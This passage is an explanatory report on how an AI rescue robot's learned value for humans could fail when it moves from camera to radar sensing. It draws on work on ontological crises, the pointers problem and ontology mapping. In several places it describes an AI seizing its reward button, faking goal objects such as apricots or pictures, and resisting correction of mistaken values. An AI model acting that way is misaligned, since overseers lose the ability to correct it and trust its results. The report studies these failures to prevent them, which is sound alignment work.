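# Keeping an AI's care for humans when it perceives them through a very different sensor

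## What does it mean for an AI to keep caring about humans through a new sensor?

An AI system that acts in the physical world perceives people only through its sensors. If engineers train it on camera footage, anything it learns about the worth of humans will come from images of faces, limbs, clothing, and people walking or lying still. The engineers may later give it a sensor that registers none of these things. Whether the system will still protect people when it perceives them so differently is a question for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. "Care" here means valuing humans in a way that guides the system's actions, whether or not it feels anything.

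Suppose a rescue robot learns from camera footage of collapsed buildings, and its trainers reward choices that lead it to a living person. It eventually learns to stop for people, steer around them and call for help. Its operators then send it into smoke and rubble, where a camera is useless, with a radio sensor that emits microwaves and records their reflections. In the sensor's data, a buried person appears as a faint pattern that shifts slightly with each breath.

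The radio sensor in this example already exists. NASA JPL's *New Technology Can Detect Heartbeats in Rubble* (2013) describes FINDER, a radar designed to detect the heartbeat and breathing of people under up to nine metres of debris. Its engineers were considering mounting it on rescue robots. FINDER helped save four people after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, according to NASA JPL's *DHS and NASA Technology Helps Save Four in Nepal Earthquake Disaster*. It reports to human rescuers, who bring their own concern for the victim, but the difficulty starts when the machine itself decides what to do about the signal.

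### From a sensor reading to a value

A sensor modality is a kind of input, such as camera images, sound, heat or radio reflections. Raw readings are too bulky to plan with, so many systems first use a neural network called an encoder to compress each reading into a shorter list of numbers. The space of all such lists is called the latent space.

The world model sits on top of this and is the AI's internal account of what exists and how it behaves. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes it as an internal simulator that lets an agent try out a plan before acting on it. Oh finds it attractive because it separates "what the world does from what the agent wants". The rescue robot's world model might predict that a slab will tip if the robot drives across it, but that prediction doesn't determine whether it matters to the robot that someone is lying underneath.

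The wanting comes from two further parts, which are easy to confuse. A reward function is the rule or signal that scores outcomes, for instance 10 points for reaching a living person. A value function is what the robot learns from those scores, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state *s*:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the average over possible futures, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Once the robot is in the field, the trainers may no longer be there to give rewards, but the robot still has the value function it learned from the rewards they gave in training.

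In Dreamer, a family of agents that Oh uses as an example, the network that predicts reward takes the latent state as its input, not the camera image. So the agent stores the lesson that people matter as a fact about a region of latent space, and the encoder determines which scenes are mapped to that region.

A toy calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose the latent space has only two coordinates, and that after training on camera footage, the first tracks the probability that a person is present. The robot gets 10 points for reaching a person, so it learns V = 10 × (first coordinate). Engineers then attach a radio encoder that they trained without fitting it to the camera's latent space.

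| What is there | Camera encoder | V | Unfitted radio encoder | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 |
| Bare rubble | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 |

The value function is still ten times the first coordinate, but the value it gives the person has dropped from 9 to 1. If continuing down the corridor is worth 4, the robot with the camera turns aside for the person, while the robot with the radio drives past, perhaps to dig in bare rubble. The radio encoder works, in that it separates people from rubble well, but it uses the opposite convention, so swapping the two coordinates would restore the 9.

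Something very like this happens in real networks. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, trained agents to drive a simulated car from pixel images, cut each network into an encoder and a controller, and joined encoders to controllers from other agents. Even when both halves came from agents trained on the same green background, with only the random seed of the training run differing, the combination averaged 175 points. With a fitted map between the two latent spaces it averaged 822. The team also compared the codes that two encoders gave to matching frames, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point the same way and 0 for codes at right angles. Without a map the average was 0.23 to 0.30, and with one it was 0.92 to 0.99. (The two codes for the person in the table have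 a similarity of 0.22.)

These controllers steer cars and have no values concerning people, and the experiment varied the scenery and the task but never the kind of sensor. It supports the narrower claim that a component that reads a latent space can become nearly useless when paired with an encoder it was not fitted to. A fitted map does not always fix this. In a lunar landing game, the same method raised one combination's score from −413 to 19, while an agent trained as a whole scored 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even small mismatches hurt performance in landing, and they warn that a simple map may fail when the type of observation changes drastically, which is the rescue robot's situation.

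*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that representations built for control can discard any structure not needed to reproduce the best achievable value. If a visible face was enough to predict reward in the footage, the robot's "person" coordinate may really track faces, which don't appear in radio data.

### Recognition, valuation and action

For its care to carry over, the robot has to do three things, each of which can fail independently: recognize that the radio signal comes from a human, value that human as it did before, and act accordingly.

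The most familiar failures are errors in recognizing humans. A robot that detects people by their breathing and heartbeat could mistake a buried rabbit for a person and spend its time digging it out. In *Method for Distinguishing Humans and Animals in Vital Signs Monitoring*, researchers recorded humans, dogs, cats and rabbits with an ultra-wideband radar, and proposed an index based on the ratio of breathing energy to heartbeat energy to tell the humans from the animals.

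The opposite error, missing a person, is worse. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that find and assess casualties in mock disasters using colour cameras, thermal cameras and radar. One radar measured breathing well from in front of the chest, but the signal was too weak from the side. Another lost the heartbeat whenever the person moved, so the robot used a loudspeaker to ask victims to keep still, which only works if they can hear and comply. The exercises also included manikins, which look human to a camera but have no pulse for a radar to detect unless they are animated.

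Valuation can fail even when recognition is perfect. Suppose engineers attach a second network to the radio encoder and train it to display "human" on the operator's screen when the encoder picks up a person. In the example above, this label could be right every time, since the encoder separates people from rubble cleanly. The planner could still receive a 1, because the value is computed separately from the same encoder output.

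In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), researchers let people move freely in plain view of robot arms running a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. The people had "zero influence" as long as they did not obstruct the workspace. The researchers count this as robustness, which is a fair description for an arm that picks up objects. But the result does not show whether the model detected the people and gave them no weight or never detected them.

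The requirement that a robot act on the value it places on people is the easiest to forget, because we tend to assume that valuing someone leads to treating them well. A robot can value someone and still harm them, since different sensors often feed different parts of its control system. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes an arm that performs its task by camera, while a separate avoidance routine relies on capacitive sensors, which detect a nearby body through changes in an electric field. Suppose a rescue robot's radio feeds its planner, but its emergency brake still depends on the camera. The planner gives a dust-covered survivor a 9 and plots a route towards them. The camera image shows only dust, so the brake never engages and the robot drives over the survivor's legs. Conversely, the arm can keep clear of a person without valuing people in particular, because its capacitive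 sensors detect people and objects alike.

### What makes a sensor radically different

Changing a camera's colours alters the input only modestly. The racing game looks different with a red background, but the input is still a grid of pixels and the track keeps its shape. A thermal camera changes the input more, because it loses colour and most surface detail, but it keeps the grid and the outline of a body. Hughes and colleagues could therefore start from the same family of image detectors for daylight and thermal images, and retrain it on each.

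Radio loses much more information. *Making the Invisible Visible* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes a radio system that recognises what people are doing behind walls, with a resolution of 10 centimetres in depth and 10 degrees in angle. At a distance of five metres, 10 degrees spans nearly 90 centimetres, which is wider than most people. At the system's wavelength of about 5 centimetres, the human body acts like a mirror, so a limb tilted to reflect the signal away from the sensor disappears from the data.

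That system turns its readings into heatmaps, but the raw signal is stranger. In *MIMORPHEUS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single echo consists of 100 channels with 1,023 samples each, and every sample is a pair of numbers, for a total of 204,600 numbers. Each channel belongs to a pair of antennas, so neighbouring channels need not correspond to neighbouring places in the room. A photograph of a person is still plausible after being shifted or flipped, but an echo changed in the same way is generally not one that any real scene could have produced.

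This suggests, as a working criterion, that a sensor is radically different when no fixed rule converts its readings into the old sensor's, because each records things the other misses. The camera records the face and clothes, while the radio detects the heartbeat behind the concrete. The difference is a matter of degree, and it need not prevent recognition. Li and colleagues report a mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, of 87.8 for actions in the open and 83.0 through walls. The difference does make supervision harder, because people can label photographs by looking at them but, as *Unsupervised Learning for Human Sensing Using Radio Signals* (2022) notes, they cannot interpret radio signals that way.

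Research funders want AI with senses of this kind. In *Extending Our Perception*, published in January by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Donoghue (2026) sets out the aim of "Hypersensory Intelligence", the joint design of AI and sensors that reach past human perception. Candidate senses include chemical sensing, light outside the visible spectrum, polarisation, ultrasound, infrasound and the sensing of fields. Donoghue observes that engineers often simplify data for human eyes, as when they turn a scanner's raw measurements into a picture for a radiologist, and lists rescue among the professions that could benefit. The research area moved into a broader one in August 2026 with its remit unchanged, and ARIA has developed a programme on machine smell from it. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, proposes a similar agenda for the next decade. Both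 are plans for capability, and Donoghue does not discuss what would happen to values that an AI had already learned from photographs.

### Three ways to change a sensor

Much depends on how long the AI keeps its old sensor once the new one arrives.

The least disruptive way to add a new sensor is to keep the old one alongside it. The robot in *MuseVLA* (2026) has thermal cameras, a radar and a microphone array next to its colour camera, and each supplies a heatmap aligned with the camera's view. *OmniVLA* (2025) likewise converts infrared, sound and radar readings into image-like form. When a radar reflection lines up with pixels that show a person, the AI can use the camera image to confirm what the radar detected. But designers add radar to detect what the camera can't see, and the camera can't confirm those detections. MuseVLA's robot uses its radar to find out which closed box has something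 in it, and the rescue robot would use its radio to find people under concrete.

Alternatively, the new sensor can replace the old one after a period of overlap. Zhang and colleagues record a person with radar and camera at once. A vision model marks 14 points on the body in the camera data, and those points become the labels for the radar echo. A network can then learn to estimate the pose from radar alone. Simultaneous recordings of one scene by two sensors are called paired data. For the rescue robot, the overlap might be a few weeks of exercises with volunteers. These recordings would cover only scenes in which both sensors work, so they could include volunteers lying in the open but not casualties under a collapsed floor.

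In the hardest case, the two sensors never register the same person at the same moment. For example, someone might install the value function that the robot learned from archive footage in a machine that has only ever had a radio, and no human can supply the missing labels by eye. Ricciardi and colleagues needed matched observations to fit their map, and got them by recolouring frames or by replaying identical actions in a game that unfolds the same way every time. Neither method works in a collapsed building. The machine can use only what it knows about humans from elsewhere, such as the fact that they breathe, and whatever structure its old and new models of the world share. Alignment researchers call a more general form of this problem an ontological crisis, in which an agent's account of what exists changes but its goals still refer to the old one.

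## What must the AI's value be about if it is to survive a change of sensor?

An agent faces an ontological crisis only if its goal refers to something that a new model of the world might leave out. Whether a value survives a change of sensor therefore depends on what the value is about. It could be about the sensor readings, a variable in the AI's world model, or a thing in the world. For the rescue robot, these would be the pixels that show a person, the robot's estimate that a person is there, and the person. While the robot uses a camera in good light, all three occur together, so a trainer who watches it turn aside for people can't tell which one it has learned to value.

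### Sensor readings

An agent whose goal refers only to its own inputs never has an ontological crisis. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, has this kind of goal. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, which is a number on one of its input channels. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. New evidence might lead it to replace classical physics with quantum physics, but its goal would stay well defined because it doesn't refer to atoms or anything else inside a hypothesis.

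Some alignment researchers have suggested a similar rule for practical systems. The AI may revise its concepts freely, but its reward function may use only symbols that directly represent possible sensor readings or motor commands. Every later version of the world model must keep those symbols, so no revision can leave the reward undefined.

The usual objection is that sensor readings are a poor thing to value. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for this. In *Environmental goals*, an article on the reference site Arbital, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is meant to put an apricot on a plate. An observer presses a reward button on seeing one there. While its abilities are limited,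 the AI can get the reward only by providing a real apricot, but as it becomes more capable it might make a convincing fake or seize the button. Yudkowsky calls the intended goal environmental because it concerns the apricot and not the signal.

That objection applies to an AI that is capable enough to cheat. A change of sensor also causes trouble for an AI that would never cheat. Suppose the robot's goal is a function U that gives a number to every possible sequence of camera frames. A radio echo is not a camera frame, so U gives it no number. AIXI avoids ontological crises because its inputs stay the same while its theories change, but a new sensor changes the inputs. De Blanc assumes that an agent's "sensor alphabet", the set of symbols its sensors can produce, is fixed, and leaves the question of replaced sensors to others.

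Engineers could replace the camera with the radio but keep the reward channel. The robot would then learn which radio patterns predict reward, but only while it had someone to supply the reward who could tell where the people were. The engineers could instead keep the camera, continue scoring its images, and use the radio only for searching. A person under concrete would then matter to the robot only to the extent that it expected to bring them into view. The robot would have a reason to dig, but no reason to leave a crushed casualty undisturbed until a medic arrived.

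### Variables in the world model

People value things in the world, not their own sense data. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that we care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables that we infer from the light reaching our eyes. We care about their true state and not just our estimate of it. Someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, even though they will never find out. We can even value the happiness of people we will never meet or think about.

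Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a mathematical version of this for artificial agents. A utility function, in this literature, is a rule that scores outcomes directly. Hibbard's agent first uses its history of actions and observations, *h*, to infer a model of its environment, *q*. It then computes utility from the model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

The sum runs over *z*, the possible histories of the model's hidden states. P(z | h, q) is the probability of each history given what the agent has observed, and u_q is the utility the agent would assign if it knew *z* was true.

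Suppose the rescue robot assigns a utility of 10 to "a person is there" and 0 to "nobody is there". If its camera images make a person 90% likely, the expected utility is 9. If smoke then blocks the camera's view and the radio data make a person 80% likely, the expected utility is 8. The change of sensor alters the probability but not the utility of 10, because "a person is there" doesn't refer to any sensor.

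This is a large advantage over valuing readings, but it depends on the robot getting the probability right. To do that, the robot has to know how likely each radio echo would be if a person were present, which it can't learn from camera footage. In effect, the unfitted radio encoder in the earlier toy example got this probability wrong.

A worse possibility is that the variable disappears. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of what, if anything, in the environment or in another world model corresponds to the latent variables in an agent's model. Some variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, but there are no ghosts for a helpful AI to make happy. Wentworth is writing about an AI that tries to learn a human's values, but the same question arises when an AI replaces its world model. If engineers train the new model on radio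 data alone, it might have a variable for "something behind the wall that moves rhythmically", covering people, dogs and perhaps a dripping pipe, but no variable for "person". The robot would then have no variable to which it could assign the 10.

The robot would face a dilemma that Wentworth describes. Its old model defines what it values but can't predict what the radio will pick up, while the new model predicts well but may leave that value undefined. Wentworth thinks there is hope for some concepts. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about the others.

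### A value function that scores concepts

A variable in a world model need not be a single number that the designers wrote down. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers a hypothetical AI that learns as the human brain does. In his picture of such a mind, one part produces thoughts and another scores them. The score of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the scores of the concepts in it:

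V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁ is the score of the first concept and w₁ reflects how prominent that concept is in the thought. In Byrnes's example, a person who comes to adore the moon will probably also like moon posters and moon-themed trading cards, and be keen to join a lunar mission. Nobody has to teach them to like these things, because the thought of each one contains the concept "moon".

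This picture is attractive for a change of sensor. If "person" scores 10, "rubble" scores 0 and both are equally prominent, then "a person under the rubble" scores 5 and "more rubble" scores 0. As long as a radio echo makes the robot think of a person, the thought inherits value from "person", even if the robot has never received a reward in connection with an echo.

The thought of driving over a person also has a person in it, so the formula must be incomplete. Byrnes suggests that when a valued thing is present at the start of a thought and gone by the end, the thought gets a negative score. He links this to the way reinforcement learning systems respond to changes in expected reward, but says he is unsure of the details.

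The larger difficulty is that the echo may not evoke the right concept. Byrnes thinks that humans have innate detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch, and help determine who gets our sympathy. They reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria. He proposes using conventional machine learning to give an AI similar detectors. But these would miss a buried person on a radio trace, who has no visible face, isn't walking and may be unable to speak. Byrnes warns that an AI that leaves humans out of its "moral circle" might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria.

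Designers might instead look inside the trained network for the concept and raise its score directly. Byrnes has discussed doing this for "human flourishing", by letting an AI watch videos and noting which artificial neurons become active when someone uses the phrase. He concedes that those neurons might instead represent a person saying the words in a video, so he would want researchers to study when they are active and what they connect to before relying on them. The rescue robot's engineers would run the same risk, because the neurons that respond to footage of people might represent human shapes in a camera image rather than people.

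If the engineers chose the wrong neurons, one might hope that a capable AI would notice and correct the mistake. An argument from Byrnes seems to support this hope. He says that someone who loves the moon would not trick themselves into believing that the moon is a paper disc taped to their ceiling, because they would judge that plan by their current values, which concern the real moon.

Unfortunately, the argument applies equally to bad values. Suppose someone has always taken the paper disc for the moon. If you explain that the moon is a huge rock far out of reach and propose that they care about that instead, they will judge the proposal by their present values. Accepting would mean giving up a moon they can easily protect for one they probably can't, which is a bad trade by those values. Similarly, Hibbard shows formally that, under some common assumptions, an agent that can modify its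 own utility function will choose not to.

Byrnes accepts that an AI could end up valuing the wrong concept. He would want an AI with bad desires to welcome changes to them and an AI with good desires to resist, but the scoring mechanism doesn't distinguish good desires from bad ones. If the robot values human shapes in camera images, then by its own values, digging for people it can't see wastes time. Present-day robots can't influence what their engineers connect to them. A much more capable system might, so it would be safer to find out what "person" means to it before then.

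### Things in the world

The trainers want the robot to care about the person under the slab, whatever its model contains. But the robot can plan only with its model, so something in the model has to represent the person. In practice, a value about things in the world therefore consists of a value on a latent variable and a rule for finding the right variable again when the model changes.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* is about the search for such a rule. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible. He chose this goal because it seems easy to define, as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The AI's designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, so its model treats a carbon atom as a basic object with no parts. Then the AI discovers that atoms have parts. The sensible response would be to conclude that a carbon atom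 was a nucleus with six protons all along, and to keep making diamond. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, and writes that nobody has even a candidate formula for it.

He also describes what might happen without it. Suppose the AI can only consider hypotheses in which everything is made of indivisible atoms. To explain its experimental results, it would have to assume that a gigantic computer, built from such atoms, was simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its sensors. It would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside the simulation and would place no value on real ones.

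The rescue robot could make a similar mistake without learning any physics. Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise whenever an AI finds a more efficient way to represent what it values, long before it revises its understanding of physics. A new sensor could easily prompt such a change. If the robot's model treats a person as a basic object with a face and a surface, the robot won't count a source of rhythmic echoes as a person, just as an AI could fail to count a cloud of protons as a diamond.

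Rebinding also raises questions that didn't come up under the old concept. The diamond maker would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee, which has many but not all of the parts that make up a human mind, is a person. In the rubble, a similar question would arise about a casualty whose heart has just stopped. On camera this is plainly a person, and a medic might still revive them, but a radar that detects heartbeats would show nothing. Rebinding "person" to "source of a heartbeat" would exclude this casualty, perhaps without anyone noticing.

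Hibbard's paper contains the beginnings of a rule. The designers specify what they care about, which can include text, images, sounds or numbers, and the agent searches its learned model for a structure that matches. He illustrates this with a tiny world of three true-or-false variables, two of which the agent observes. The agent can infer the third because the two it observes run through a cycle of seven steps, which two such variables could not produce alone. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". Once the agent has learned how its world works, that description fits exactly one variable, so the agent's value is about a variable it has never observed.

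Hibbard also gave the agent a way to overwrite its own inputs and showed that the agent would not use it. The cycle has a 1% chance of being disturbed at each step, so an agent that blinded itself would soon lose track of the hidden variable and score fewer matches. By the same reasoning, an agent that values people should use a new sensor that helps it locate them, while an agent that values camera images of people would use radio only if it led to more images.

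It is uncertain how far this carries over to a real robot. Hibbard gives two worked examples but no general proof, and he assumes that algorithms for matching specifications to models will be available. He acknowledges that a specification may match nothing or several things. A folder of photographs would probably match nothing in a model built from radio data. A specification that also included breathing and a heartbeat would be more likely to match a person, but it might also match a buried rabbit unless the designers made it more precise.

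### People or pictures of people?

Hibbard's designers can write down what they mean, but a network that learns from footage has to work it out from examples, and every example of a person in camera footage is also an example of a picture of a person. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, gives the example of a teacher showing an AI a strawberry. The AI receives a pattern of pixels. The teacher means the object that caused the pixels, but the AI might learn that "strawberry" refers to the pixels themselves, and later satisfy its goal by holding a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam.

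The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong is more hopeful about this than most. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he considers an AI that gets a high reward for videos of happy people and a lower one for videos of sad people. The standard fear is that it will fill the universe with videos of happy people. Armstrong grants that a goal about videos will always fit the training data best, since videos are what the AI saw. But an AI with a good world model also knows that humans, who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, caused the videos. A goal about those humans' happiness isn't very complicated, and it fits the data far better than one about, say, stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He therefore expects the intended goal to be near the top of the list of candidate goals, where designers could find it once they had ruled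 out the videos. He calls this a "strong belief" but adds, "I have not proven this result."

One reply is that a rich world model contains an enormous number of possible goals, so the intended one might get only a tiny share of the probability. But the model would also contain an enormous number of variations on "happy humans", and many of them might be good enough. Nobody has shown whether the number of possible goals or the number of good enough variations grows faster as models become more detailed.

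Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a more serious problem. When a human labels a strawberry, the strawberry causes the human to see it, judge that it is a strawberry, and press a button. Concepts later in this causal chain predict the labels better because they also capture the human's mistakes. If the human slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, a theory of what causes the button press can explain the label, but a theory of strawberries can't. An AI that comes to understand its trainers better could therefore move away from the concept they intended.

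Even a few labelling mistakes can strongly favour a value about appearance over one about people. Suppose a trainer labels 1,000 clips for the rescue robot and mistakes a manikin for a person in ten of them. "Looks like a person" predicts all 1,000 labels, while "is a person" gets ten wrong. If both hypotheses allow a 1% chance that any given label is a random error, the data favour "looks like a person" by (0.99 / 0.01)¹⁰, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ to one. Armstrong's simple rival would need a prior advantage larger than that to win. If the trainer is never fooled, the two hypotheses fit equally well, and which one the AI learns depends on its preference for one kind of concept over another.

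One way out is to separate the goal from the labels. The hypothesis "the goal is people, and the trainer judges by looks" predicts the ten mistakes as well as its rival does. This helps only if the AI treats the trainer's judgement as evidence about the goal and not as the goal itself. Yudkowsky discusses forbidding the learned concept from depending on the AI's model of the trainer. He worries that a sufficiently intelligent system would reintroduce that model as what looks like a very complicated property of strawberries, but he doesn't think the problem is impossible to solve.

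More camera footage of real people will not settle which concept the robot has learned, because in such footage people and pictures of people always come together. A radio can separate them:

| Situation | Camera | Radio | Value if about pictures | Value if about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the open | Human shape | Breathing | 10 | 10 |
| Person under a slab | Rubble | Breathing | 0 | 10 |
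| Manikin in the open | Human shape | No breathing | 10 | 0 |

The table assumes that the robot interprets both sensors correctly. Almost all its training cases were like the top row, where the two values agree. With the radio, it encounters cases like the middle row, and a robot that learned to value pictures will drive past the buried person. It behaves as it always has, but until then nobody could tell which value it had learned.

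It would be better to find this out before a rescue, and Armstrong describes a way to start. In his example, images with a zero above another zero are labelled "zero", and images with a one above another one are labelled "one". The label might depend on the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of smaller curves. If the AI also sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, and so which interpretations it needs to tell apart. Similarly, unlabelled recordings from a camera and a radio could show the robot that people and pictures of people can occur separately. Someone would still have to say which of them matters, and that choice is part of what Armstrong calls concept extrapolation.

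The radio might also introduce a new version of the same error, in which "person" comes to mean "an echo that looks like breathing". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, has suggested a way to use two sensors to define what they detect. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where a glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally. In its example, two sensors each fire on 0.1% of time steps, but the second fires exactly 100 steps after the first a hundred times more often than chance would predict. Scientists who didn't know the rules could still define a glider as whatever causes that correlation or, more precisely, as the latest common cause of both signals.

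For the rescue robot, the two signals would be a human shape on camera and a breathing pattern on radio. The camera image can't be their common cause, because an image doesn't produce radio echoes. The earthquake that trapped the person may have contributed to both, but it came earlier. The latest common cause is the body in front of the sensors, which is close to what the trainers meant. ARC acknowledges that a machine built to fool both sensors could also explain a tiny part of the correlation, and says it is "just not sure" that looking for the latest common cause will work. The method also requires paired data from both sensors. A robot without any would have to look for the counterpart of "person" by comparing the structure of its old and new models, as de Blanc proposes.

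## Can the value be translated by comparing the old and new models of the world?

De Blanc proposes keeping the old value unchanged and matching states in the new model to states in the old one. The agent then gives each new state the value of its match. Nobody has to specify the matches by hand, because the agent can work them out from how the two models behave.

### A dictionary between two models

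De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends on that state. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. For each action *x*, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state given the current state. An observation matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol given the state.

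The dictionary is a matrix φ with one column for each new state. The column lists the probabilities that this new state corresponds to each of the old ones. If U is the old utility function, the translated one is U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U":

(U∘φ)(new state) = Σ φ(old state, new state) × U(old state)

The rescue robot assigns a value of 10 to "person" and 0 to "rubble", so a radio state that φ matches to "person" with probability 0.8 and to "rubble" with probability 0.2 is worth 8.

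To find φ, de Blanc looks for the map that comes closest to a pure relabelling. He adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse, and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Start with a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor symbols. The agent therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

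Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), added up over the columns. It is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and infinite when the approximation *q* rules out something that *p* allows. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, which gives the matrices incompatible sizes. The version above follows the paper's text.)

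De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which makes small improvements until none is left, from ten random starting points. The search found several local optima, and this was the best φ:

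| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The extra square in the middle is roughly an even mix of old squares 2 and 3, and all the utility goes to the right end, as we would intuitively expect.

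The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see when it is there. If the goal had been the third of the four squares, the same φ would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a sensible compromise, but it makes the goal less precise. De Blanc says that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the end squares, but the middle square of the five comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

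He describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The corridor has nine states in total, and a rescue robot's models would have far more.

### When the sensor changes too

The corridor agent sees the same three symbols before and after its discovery. Below, this report extends de Blanc's method to cases where the sensors and motors are replaced. This extension is not a result from his paper.

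Suppose the agent loses its eyes and gets a device that hums, clicks or buzzes. The old model, translated through φ, predicts how often the agent will see the left end. The new model predicts how often it will hear a hum. Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same symbol. These models have no symbols in common, so both sensor terms drop out of the formula.

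The movement terms remain, and in the corridor they still rule out the most obvious mistake, matching the new corridor to a mirror image of the old one. The mirror map pairs the new right end with the old left end. In the old model, an agent that steps left from the left end stays where it is, but in the new model, an agent that steps left from the right end moves one square. The translated old model gives that move a probability of zero, so the misfit is infinite. For de Blanc's best map, the movement terms add up to about 7 (with natural logarithms).

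This is encouraging for the rescue robot, which keeps its wheels and arm when it gets a radio. Its actions mean the same thing in both models, so they can be used to match the old model to the new one, even though no sensor reading can.

Suppose engineers copy the agent's values into a different machine, with new sensors and with two motor commands called "red" and "blue". The agent has to guess which command corresponds to "left". The straight map fits best if it pairs red with left, but the mirror map fits just as well if it pairs red with right, because the corridor has the same structure from either end. The mirror map puts all the utility on the wrong end, and the agent can't detect this from the score. A single familiar sensor that distinguished the two ends would let the agent identify the correct map.

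A tie can also arise when the motors stay the same. Suppose the old model has one state for an unconscious person under a slab, worth 10, and another for a training dummy, worth 0. The person and the dummy both stay put when the robot waits, shift when it pushes and come free when it lifts the slab. They differed only in the face on camera. They also differ on the radio, because the person is breathing, so the new model has two states as well. But matching the breathing state to "dummy" and the still state to "person" leaves every movement term unchanged. The correct map gives the person a value of 10, while this swapped map gives that value to the dummy. A map that splits each state evenly fits worse than either, so the search will settle on one of the two depending on where it started.

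Taking the best of ten runs would hide this problem. It would be safer to keep every map that fits about equally well and check whether the same things come out as valuable under each one. Engineers can also keep an old sensor, such as a microphone, whose symbols mean the same in both models, or add actions that people and dummies respond to differently, such as calling out and waiting for an answer. But a casualty who can't move or answer is the hardest to tell from a dummy this way, and may be the one who most needs help.

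### Matching latent spaces without paired data

Modern neural networks turn inputs into points in a latent space. They rarely come with a short list of states and a transition matrix for each action, so recent methods compare the distances between points instead. These methods rely on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that large models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane" in both an image model and a language model, the pattern of distances might let us match each point in one model to its counterpart in the other.

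In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested whether ten classes of object could be matched to their names by comparing distances within an image model and a language model. They averaged the image model's codes for each class and the language model's codes for each name, then searched for the pairing that made the distances between classes best agree with the distances between names. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million pairings, few enough to check them all. Random pairing gets 10% of the classes right on average. The best image model reached 80% on one set of images and 100% on another. They then used an algorithm to sort images into ten clusters and matched the clusters to words. This classified up to 51.1% of the images correctly without the system ever being told what any image showed.

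For the rescue robot, the worry is that a camera and a radio may disagree about what resembles what. A manikin looks like a person on camera, but on radio it is as still as rubble. Here are some invented distances that reflect this:

| Pair | Distance in camera space | Distance in radio space |
|---|---|---|
| Person and manikin | 1 | 5 |
| Person and rubble | 6 | 6 |
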